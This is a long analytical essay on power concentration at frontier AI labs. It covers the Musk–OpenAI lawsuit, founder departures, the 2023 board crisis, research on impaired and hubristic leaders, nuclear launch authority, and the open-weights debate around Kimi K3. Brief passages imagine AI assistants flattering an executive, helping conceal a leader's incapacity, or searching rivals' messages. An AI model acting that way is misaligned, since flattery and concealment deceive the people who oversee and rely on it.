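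Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to a Chinese-language analysis on Mondaq. No court has decided whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the charity. Musk insists that they stole it and that only the date was in dispute. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the case a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal, but a party normally has to wait until the whole case ends, and other parts of this one are unfinished. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published on 26 November, still mentions the appeal only as something Musk said he would do.

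The rest of the case is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing them. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about the remaining claims because competition in AI is so fierce, and in July she appointed a mediator, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, due to go to trial on 15 March 2027.

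### Who has stayed and who has left

OpenAI's history is too eventful to be a fair sample, so the table covers seven labs, including some where little has happened. Anthropic's figure is from October 2026 and the others are from early 2026.

| Lab | Founders | Still there | Why the others left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2010) | 3 | 2 | Mustafa Suleyman moved to another job at Google after complaints about his management |
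| OpenAI (2015) | 11 | 3 | Musk quarrelled over control; Sutskever left six months after the 2023 crisis; most others took new jobs |
| Anthropic (2021) | 7 | 7 | |
| xAI (2023) | 12 | 1 | Rival offers, new ventures, one illness, a reorganisation |
| Mistral (2023) | 3 | 3 | |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | 3 | 2 | Daniel Gross joined Meta |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | 6 | 3 | One joined Meta; two joined OpenAI, one of them after a dispute |

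Twenty-four of the 45 founders had left their labs. Nineteen of them left OpenAI or xAI, the two labs that Musk helped to found, though most of the departures from OpenAI came after his.

Only about four of the departures clearly followed a quarrel or a complaint. At least as many founders left for better offers. Meta and OpenAI were paying enormous sums for researchers in 2025 and 2026, and a founder of a young company could accept such an offer without having a grievance. Thinking Machines, which Murati started after leaving OpenAI, lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it had parted ways with Barret Zoph, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him and another founder, Luke Metz. The two companies disagreed about the circumstances.

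xAI's case is harder to classify. All eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by March 2026. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024. Christian Szegedy joined a start-up, and Igor Babuschkin set up an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. Greg Yang stepped back because of Lyme disease. Most of the rest left within weeks of one another in early 2026, around the time SpaceX absorbed the company. Musk said that a reorganisation had required parting with some people but didn't name them, so several of these departures may have been dismissals. He also said that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. By November its name in the Texas case was SpaceX Super Intelligence.

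Musk had the votes to control xAI both before and after the departures. At OpenAI, far fewer people had left when four directors changed the chief executive over a weekend. Counting departures is therefore a poor way to measure instability. A lab can lose nearly all its founders without any change of control, but it loses the people senior enough to argue with the founder who stays.

### Are AI labs worse than other start-ups?

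Founders of ordinary start-ups also often leave or lose their positions. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), he reported that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and that fewer than a quarter were still in charge when their company went public. Four out of five of those who stepped down did so unwillingly.

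By that standard, the leaders of AI labs have been unusually secure. Of the seven labs in the table, only Safe Superintelligence had permanently lost its first chief executive by early 2026, when Gross left and Sutskever took over. (This counts Altman as OpenAI's first, since he took the title in 2019.) This may be partly because investors usually push a founder out when they think a professional manager would do better, and few want to replace a celebrated AI researcher. Some of these leaders also had enough votes to block their removal. The comparison is rough because three of the labs were less than three years old.

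People often credit Wasserman with the claim that conflict between founders destroys 65% of start-ups. The figure comes from a survey published in 1989, in which venture capitalists blamed problems in the management team for 65% of the failures among their companies. It doesn't measure how often founders quarrel, because it includes failures blamed on managers who were bad at their jobs and leaves out all the companies that survived.

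Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012) found that teams of former colleagues were more stable than teams of friends or relatives, and that each friendship within a team raised the rate of founder departures by nearly 30%. He attributes this to friends avoiding awkward conversations until it is too late. Sutskever and Brockman described doing this in 2017, when they wrote that they had kept quiet about control because they were afraid of harming the relationship. Anthropic's seven founders had worked together at OpenAI and have stayed together for nearly six years, which fits the pattern. But two of them are brother and sister, which should have made the group less stable, and one group doesn't prove much either way.

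A sudden loss of control is much rarer than a departure. By early 2026 the seven labs had operated for a combined total of about 40 years, and the five days at OpenAI are the only clear case. That would imply a rate of 2 or 3% per lab per year. But with only one event, the true rate could easily be well under 1% or above 10%, and it could change as control of a lab becomes more valuable.

### Who was in charge during the crisis?

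OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose its chief executive and used it three times in five days, appointing Murati, then Shear, then Altman again. By the end it was choosing whoever the staff and Microsoft would accept. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it ran the data centres that OpenAI depended on, had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and could offer every employee a job. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors, and he described their role as making suggestions. They vetoed at least two of the candidates, and another later joined the board.

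The 700 employees who signed the letter had mixed motives, and not all of them signed out of confidence in Altman. Many owned shares and expected to sell some of them in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some signed because they thought the alternative was worse. According to trial coverage on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed only because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

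There is no public sign that anyone misused a model during those days, and ChatGPT stayed online. The models of 2023 couldn't have helped anyone win the dispute. In a future crisis, a faction might have a system that could search the other side's messages for damaging material, or continue the research without the people who walked out.

The second possibility matters more, because the staff won by threatening to leave, and automation would weaken that threat against either the directors or a chief executive. In 2023 the staff used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, so the board could never rely on the threat as a check.

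The merger talks show that a crisis can also concentrate control. If Anthropic had taken over OpenAI, two of today's three leading labs would probably have had the same leadership because of a decision a handful of people made in a weekend.

### What happened to safety work?

Safety research at OpenAI lost people and status after the crisis. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That October the company disbanded a second group, which had advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Campbell testified that about half her team left the company instead of taking another job there.

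It is hard to say how much of this the quarrel caused. ChatGPT had turned OpenAI into a business with customers and competitors, which would have put pressure on long-term research even if everyone had been on good terms. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company better. OpenAI said it was spreading safety work across its research teams. Still, the directors most worried about Altman had used their one chance to remove him and failed, and a researcher who wanted to challenge him in 2024 had fewer senior allies than before.

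Other labs partly benefited from OpenAI's loss. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, to do much the same work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on making AI do what people intend. He moved to Thinking Machines six months later. For the world as a whole, it matters whether safety researchers are at the labs that build the most dangerous systems. xAI exists partly because its founder fell out with OpenAI, and Campbell testified that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

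### New rivals and a faster race

Several of the leading labs exist because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that all of them feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which OpenAI was supposed to prevent. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to build AI in their own way, Musk started xAI, and Sutskever and Murati each founded a company after the events of 2023. Four of the seven labs in the table have founders who came from OpenAI.

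This has spread control of frontier AI across more companies. If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI, the Pentagon would have had one fewer AI supplier in 2026, and perhaps none that refused its demands.

The same splits made the race harder to slow down. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and says it held it back partly to avoid setting off a race. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing rumours about a rival chatbot from Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely, helped speed up the race even though it hadn't released its chatbot. OpenAI's leaders knew what their former colleagues were capable of, which probably made the threat more credible.

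People who change labs also take knowledge with them. xAI has accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets. A judge dismissed the case, and xAI asked an appeals court to revive it in August, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). Whatever the merits of that claim, constant hiring between labs makes it harder for any of them to stay far ahead, which reduces the danger of one lab overpowering the rest. It also means a lab that pauses for safety can expect its rivals to catch up quickly.

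Some of the AI race would have happened without the splits among founders. Google and Meta had the money and the researchers, and investors would have paid somebody to compete with OpenAI. The splits added perhaps two serious competitors at the frontier, Anthropic and xAI. At both, the founders arranged the voting rights so that outsiders could not easily remove them. Musk got full control at xAI, having told his partners at OpenAI in 2017 that he needed it because lacking it had hurt him before.

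## How much depends on one person's mind and health?

If nobody can remove a lab's founder, a great deal depends on the founder's judgement. A stroke, dementia, severe depression or many years of being obeyed could impair that judgement and change how the founder uses power. People who distrust small groups sometimes call this the risk that a leader will go mad, but that term is too vague to measure because it combines illness, arrogance and cruelty. Most of the evidence on all three is about politicians, because far more biographies have been written about them than about company founders.

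### Mental illness in American presidents

Three psychiatrists at Duke University, Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz, published *Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974* in 2006. Davidson gathered material from biographies of 37 presidents, which the three analysed together (Duke Chronicle's *Study posits presidents had mental illness* (2006)). They looked for lasting symptoms that met the formal definition of a disorder and visibly affected the president's personality, relationships or work (Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018)).

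By that standard, 18 of the 37 presidents (49%) had a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives. About one in four had depression, and ten (27%) had a disorder while in office, according to the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president*. The psychiatrists thought that in most of these ten cases the disorder "probably impaired job performance", as quoted in History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions*. Franklin Pierce lost his son in a railway accident just before his inauguration, and associates thought he was no longer the man who had campaigned for the job.

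The psychiatrists considered the 49% similar to the rate among Americans in general, which makes it less alarming. Swartz later said that having a mental illness is not the same as being unfit for office. Abraham Lincoln, whom many historians describe as severely depressed, is the usual example of a president who was ill and governed well.

Diagnosing people from their biographies is also unreliable. A president who writes despairing letters leaves more evidence than one who hides his despair, and a biographer who knows a presidency failed may look harder for a cause. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined. Its ethicist told Swartz that the 2006 paper should not have made diagnoses, but that its conclusions were cautious enough to be acceptable.

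The results also depend heavily on what counts as a problem. *Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons* cites a review of biographies of 46 statesmen and national leaders in which only 15% showed no psychopathology. By contrast, in an informal survey by the UK Parliament in 2008, one in five members reported personal experience of a mental health problem. Some may have kept quiet, since one in three felt that stigma discouraged openness.

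Whether anyone can act when a leader falls ill matters more to the risks of concentrated power than how many leaders fall ill. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and stayed in office for another 17 months. His wife and his doctor controlled who could see him and hid his condition from the public. In the eighteenth century, the doctor of the mentally ill Danish king Christian VII effectively ruled the country until his enemies had him executed. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025), in *Mental incapacity in high office*, warn that many democracies have no legal provisions for an incapacitated leader, or only vague or untested ones, and that autocracies are more likely to cover up an illness.

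AI could make such a cover-up easier. A chief executive who works mainly through AI assistants has less need to meet people, and the assistants could write clear, confident messages in the executive's name.

### Hubris

A leader can also lose touch with reality without being ill in any ordinary sense. David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a neurologist, began to define what he calls "hubris syndrome" in 2006. In 2009, he and Davidson proposed criteria for it in the journal *Brain*, describing it as a personality change brought on by power, particularly after years of great success with few constraints. Owen (2010) adds in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* that the syndrome tends to fade once the person loses power.

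Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs. A leader needs at least three, including at least one of the five that don't already belong to a recognised personality disorder. Those five are treating one's own interests as identical to the nation's or organisation's, using the royal "we", being certain that history or God will vindicate one, acting recklessly, and being so sure of a moral cause that cost and practicality stop mattering. They applied the list to a century of US presidents and British prime ministers. They judged that Neville Chamberlain and Margaret Thatcher probably developed the syndrome and that Clement Attlee and Harold Macmillan did not, according to Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*

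Hubris syndrome is not an official diagnosis, and this is weak evidence that it should be one. The two men who wrote the criteria also judged the leaders, and they knew how each career had ended. One of them, Owen, had led a party that opposed Thatcher's. Nobody has established that independent experts would agree on who has the syndrome, and the leaders themselves are unlikely to agree to be examined.

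Owen's discussion of Franklin Roosevelt illustrates the difficulty. Owen concludes that Roosevelt had hubristic traits without having the syndrome. Soon after winning a landslide in 1936, Roosevelt tried to add six judges to the Supreme Court, and the Senate rejected the plan by 70 votes to 20. Although this looks like a clear case of hubris, Jeff Shesol, whose book on the episode Owen cites, argues that Roosevelt had thought the plan through and that many Americans agreed something had to be done about the court.

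Owen is more persuasive about what keeps such traits in check. Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe, who used to call him a damned fool to his face, died in April 1936, less than a year before Roosevelt proposed enlarging the Supreme Court. In 1940 Clementine Churchill warned her husband in a letter that his contempt for colleagues would soon stop them offering any ideas. Owen chose these stories to fit his theory, and plenty of leaders must have lost a frank adviser without doing anything foolish. Still, outsiders can sometimes find out whether anybody can contradict the person in charge, and they don't need a diagnosis to do it.

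### Does it matter who is in charge?

An impaired leader might do little harm if officials, laws and economic forces decide most things anyway. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader is a poor test of this, because a bad economy can itself cause the change. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked only at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. A heart attack is unlikely to depend on the state of the economy, whereas an assassination might. Jones and Olken found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000.

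For each leader who died, the paper compared the country's average economic growth over the five years before the death with the five years after it. Growth in these countries was erratic even when the leader stayed the same. On the paper's figures, the change from one five-year average to the next had a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. If leaders made no difference, the changes around deaths should have been just as variable, but their variance was 31% higher, giving a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

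From this small excess, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, a country growing at 3.5% would end up about a third richer than one growing at 2%. As a check, they reran the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. There was no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocracies, it was strongest in those with no political parties or legislature. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

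This is the best evidence that one person's mind matters most where nobody can overrule it, but it has limits. Only about 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the study could have missed a modest effect there, and two other ways of classifying countries did show some signs of one. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the study measures how much leaders differ and doesn't imply that autocrats are bad for growth. *Leader Value Added* points out that it also reveals little about any particular leader. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are too rare for 57 deaths to rule out an effect.

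Nobody has done a similar study of AI companies, but Nvidia, one of their important suppliers, has just lost its founder. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after running the company for 33 years. He had apologised for infidelity, and the board was looking into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. He was not ill. The board said it had no reason to think that anyone had compromised company secrets. Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% early that day before recovering some of the loss, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026).

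Investors evidently feared that a lot depended on Huang. But five days later, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, well above forecasts, and raised its own growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called it "business as usual" (Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*). The revenue is little evidence of how Nvidia will do without Huang, since the quarter had ended before he left, and it is too early to know how the company's strategy will fare.

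Nvidia was able to change its leader. Huang said he was willing to return, and a vocal group of employees wanted him back, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*. The board refused to reinstate him. A founder with a majority of the votes could have replaced the board.

### Does power corrupt, or attract the corrupt?

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them or because they were like that before. If power changed them, limiting how much of it anyone has and for how long would help. If they were always like that, choosing leaders carefully would help more.

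Jones and Olken tried a crude test of whether rulers become worse over time. If they do, economic growth should improve more after the death of a long-serving ruler. But a ruler's time in office did not predict how growth changed after their death. Growth is a poor measure of virtue, so this counts only slightly against Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt.

In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power over somebody, and others to recall somebody having power over them. Then they asked everyone to draw a letter E on their forehead. People who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view.

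Later attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly failed. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt, which found no evidence of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and online. Only their American online sample had a result in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect. That is compatible with no effect or a moderate one in either direction.

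Lammers and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because the exercise works differently depending on how easily people can recall an experience of power. This may be right, but it makes the original claim harder to disprove. Related findings have been no more reliable. In the five experiments of *When those who know do share*, with 1,305 participants, power did not make people less willing to share information. In *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) repeated a study in which people of higher social class had behaved less ethically, and found an effect of class in only one of four attempts.

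Power could still be harmful despite these failures, because spending a few minutes remembering a time you were in charge is very different from running a country for 20 years. Close elections are a better test, because the winner and the runner-up are probably similar people and only one of them gets the job. Bastos (2025), in *The Private Gains from Political Office*, used them to study how Brazilian mayors' wealth changed in office. The average mayor gained little compared with the runner-up, but where local institutions were weak, mayors gained an extra 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year. So the job's effect depended heavily on what mayors could get away with, although personal enrichment is only a small part of what people fear from a ruler.

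People who compare a dominant AI project to Tolkien's One Ring, which corrupts anyone who uses it, propose a mechanism that would fit this result. Most people have a mixture of generous and selfish desires. Others reward them for acting on the generous ones and punish them for acting on the selfish ones, and over time this shapes what they want as well as what they do. A very powerful person no longer depends on those rewards or fears those punishments. Subordinates also hide bad news, so the leader's picture of the world becomes less accurate. Someone who did something slightly wrong to gain power may find excuses for it, which makes the next wrong easier.

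The account is plausible, and Howe gave Roosevelt the kind of correction that would be missing. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and people disagree about whether a typical person with total power would act well. If AI replaced the engineers a chief executive still needs, it would remove the last people whose opinions the executive can't ignore. AI staff trained to please might never tell the executive that a plan was stupid.

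Power may also attract people who are likely to abuse it. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), are most worried about people who combine psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They think such people are more likely than others to gain power, because they want it badly and have few scruples about how they get it. Impulsive ones tend to ruin their own chances, so the dangerous ones are those who can plan and hide these traits.

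If Althaus and Baumann are right, a small group in power is not a random sample of humanity, and the prospect of controlling powerful AI would skew it further by attracting more ruthless competitors. They suggest developing tests for malevolence that are hard to fake, but none is ready for use on chief executives, and a bad one could be used against rivals. Their historical examples come mostly from revolutions and one-party states, where killing opponents was a way to get promoted. Ambition and perhaps some ruthlessness help people found technology companies, but founders usually also have to persuade talented people to join them.

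### One ruler or seven?

If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of becoming seriously impaired, the chance of impairment within 20 years is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

The 1% is only an illustration. The Duke psychiatrists counted ten presidents who had a disorder in office over about 185 years. If six of them did their jobs worse as a result, that is roughly 3% a year, or a 46% chance of at least one case over 20 years. But a president who works less well through a depression may not endanger the country, so the rate of serious impairment could be much lower. At 0.2% a year, the chance over 20 years is only 4%.

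Term limits restrict how long an impaired leader can stay in charge and make a very old leader less likely. They don't change the total risk of impairment over time if each successor faces the same yearly risk.

The more people are in charge, the more likely it is that at least one is impaired. The table uses the same 1% rate and assumes that nobody recovers or leaves and that members' illnesses are independent.

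| People in the group | Chance that at least one becomes impaired within 20 years | Chance that a majority do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 7 | 76% | 2% |

If any one of seven people can do something disastrous alone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the chance that someone impaired could do it is about four times as high as with a single ruler. If the act needs a majority, the group is much safer than a single ruler. This difference is the reason for rules that require several people's consent.

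The 2% figure is too optimistic for two reasons. First, one impaired member can decide a vote when the other six are split three to three. If those six voted at random, this would happen 31% of the time. Real colleagues agree more often than that, but they may well be evenly divided on the hardest decisions. Second, the members' failings are probably connected, and having seven members gives no protection against a delusion they all share. They work under the same stress, hear the same flattery and may be afraid of the same dominant colleague. Owen thinks whole professions can suffer from hubris together, and cites bankers before the 2008 financial crisis.

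A group does have an advantage that the table leaves out. Its healthy members may notice that a colleague is ill and replace them. A single ruler with a loyal household may have nobody willing to do this, as happened during Wilson's presidency.

### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

The closest existing case of dependence on one mind is the US president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. The president may consult advisers but doesn't need anyone's agreement, including the defence secretary's. A military aide carrying the attack options stays nearby, and the president has a card with codes that prove their identity. Once officers at a command centre have confirmed the president's identity, they send the order to the crews, and land-based missiles could be in the air within minutes.

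Nuclear missile crews work in pairs or larger teams, so no officer can launch alone. But their job is to check that an order is genuine, and an order from an impaired president would pass that check. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

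A year later, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. The launch procedure gave him no such power, so if the story is true, the main protection against an impaired president was a subordinate willing to go outside the procedure. Officers may also refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether an order was illegal. The Constitution's 25th Amendment lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet remove an incapacitated president from power. That would work for a president in a coma, but it is much too slow to stop one who suddenly orders an attack, and nobody has ever used it against a president's will.

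There are serious reasons to let the US president alone order a nuclear strike. A president who learned of incoming missiles might have only a few minutes to respond, and giving the decision to one elected civilian keeps it away from generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. In that case, concentrating authority made another attack less likely.

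No president has used nuclear weapons in the 81 years since 1945, but this is only partly reassuring. If there had been a 1% chance every year that an impaired president would order a launch, there would still have been a 44% chance of no such order in that time. The record makes a risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

The argument from speed is much weaker for AI. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, which is long enough to consult a second person, though a company under cyberattack might need to act faster. A nuclear launch is impossible to hide and takes many people to carry out, but someone in sole charge of a frontier model could misuse it in small steps that nobody else saw, with AI systems doing the work of officers like Hering.

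## What forms can wider access take?

People use "democratising AI" to mean at least five different things, which put different people in charge. A company can let anyone pay to use its model, or it can publish the model's weights. Several companies can build rival models. Governments or universities can train their own models. A wider public can own shares in a lab or vote on how it runs.

The table compares forms of wider access against the risks that members of a small group will abuse their control, quarrel, become impaired or come to want different things.

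| Form | How it works | What it guards against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Anyone can use the model on the developer's computers, under the developer's rules | Some abuse, because users gain similar abilities and may notice changes | The developer can still alter or withdraw the model, so a quarrel, an illness or a change of aims can affect every user |
| Published weights | Anyone can download the model, change it and run it | All four failures, but only if they come after publication, and only for that version | Newer and unreleased models, flaws already in the weights, misuse by people who download them |
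| Rival developers | Several companies build models of similar ability | Any failure within one company, since customers and staff can go elsewhere | Failures that affect all the companies, and pressure to race |
| Public or international labs | Governments or universities own the computers and train the models | Abuse or impairment of a private owner | Abuse by the governments in charge, and deadlock if they want different things |
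| Wider ownership or votes | More people hold shares or choose the directors | An abusive or impaired leader whom the voters can remove | Managers' day-to-day control, and divided owners |

### Selling access to everyone

Nearly everyone who uses frontier AI has hosted access. OpenAI has especially ambitious plans for spreading this kind of access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that superintelligence could leave power with a few companies or with people in general, and that OpenAI wants to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He added that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to AI labs alone. In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America.

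Altman had made a similar argument earlier in April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. In a blog post that day, he used Tolkien's ring of power to describe how the prospect of controlling AGI affects people. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring", as quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He proposed doing this by empowering individuals and making sure the democratic system stays in control.

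Critics can object that a ChatGPT subscription still leaves OpenAI in control of the technology. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) points out that outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's proprietary models. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, but not those of its strongest ones. The comparison with electricity also supports the critics. A power company can cut customers off, but it can't slant the advice they receive, as an AI company could. In most places, a regulator also limits the power company's prices and requires it to serve everyone.

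Altman could reply that democratic control is the other half of his plan, but Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* says he uses OpenAI's resources to fight efforts to put the company under democratic oversight. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October he discussed three possible futures with his staff. In one, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the most capable models. In another, the leading labs merge. In the third, one company gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), Altman preferred the inspectors and rejected the single winner, but he also said that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree. I don't doubt that he would like an inspectorate, but for now OpenAI is selling access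 without democratic control.

Hosted access still has some value as a check. If a company sells the same model its staff use, without a long delay, it narrows the gap between what they can do and what everyone else can do. *Our principles* contains no promise to do that. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more "resilience" (society's ability to withstand AI's dangers). That may be wise, but OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun.

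### Publishing the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of that version for good. A hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected when the US government's order took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026. It would also be safe from a boardroom feud or a founder's breakdown at the company that made the model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made one of the fullest arguments for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal that year to license frontier AI. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. On this view, a regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to limit the public to a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full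 model, which would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else if AI becomes very powerful.

Howard argues that some people who want power will steal the weights or bribe somebody for them, and others will work their way into senior positions at the labs or at the government departments that supervise them. A licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Althaus and Baumann similarly worry that ruthless people are drawn to positions of power, so a regime meant to keep AI from people who would misuse it could attract them.

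He proposes trusting the public instead. He argues that most people are not malicious and that, with full access to good models, they would find and counter threats that a few employees would miss. He would regulate harmful uses rather than the models, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA.

Howard's argument about insiders has held up well. Anthropic's split between Fable, for the public, and Mythos, for approved organisations, is very close to the two-tier world he described, though it came about without a licensing law. His assumptions about cost and timing have aged badly. He thought that an organisation could train a leading model for around $100 million, and that gamers might pool their home computers to train one. A frontier model now costs billions. He also thought there was plenty of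 time, and cited an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they are roughly right, the insiders' advantage could soon be much larger, but so could the harm from publishing something dangerous that nobody can recall.

Publishing weights can also increase the publisher's own power, because a free model can take customers from small competitors while the publisher keeps a better model to sell. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to act before a rival such as Stability did, because he thought such a release discouraged others from publishing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's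 lawsuit, and Willison reproduces it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument over open weights became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, launched Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. In its launch announcement, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models in its tests (Kimi, 2026). In blind comparisons run by the testing company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

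Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. At 1.56 terabytes, they would fit on an ordinary external hard disk. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence requires a business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells access to hosted models and its group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. Even so, customers could already choose among seven providers of K3 on one marketplace.

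US officials were by then considering action against Chinese open models, including sanctions on labs they accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). In a letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of companies led by Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged Washington on 24 July not to restrict open weights. Thirty-two organisations had signed by that evening, and more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon, Meta and SpaceX. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed, while Anthropic never did.

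The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not safe either, since hackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, while open weights would let more people look for flaws and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They also ask for other measures, including more computing power for start-ups and researchers.

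Most of the letter's signatories would benefit from what they were asking for. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent those chips out, and start-ups save money when they don't have to pay a frontier lab. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing because the letter includes no request for companies to publish their own weights.

Anthropic's refusal led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He admitted that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield Anthropic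 from competition, but said it wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

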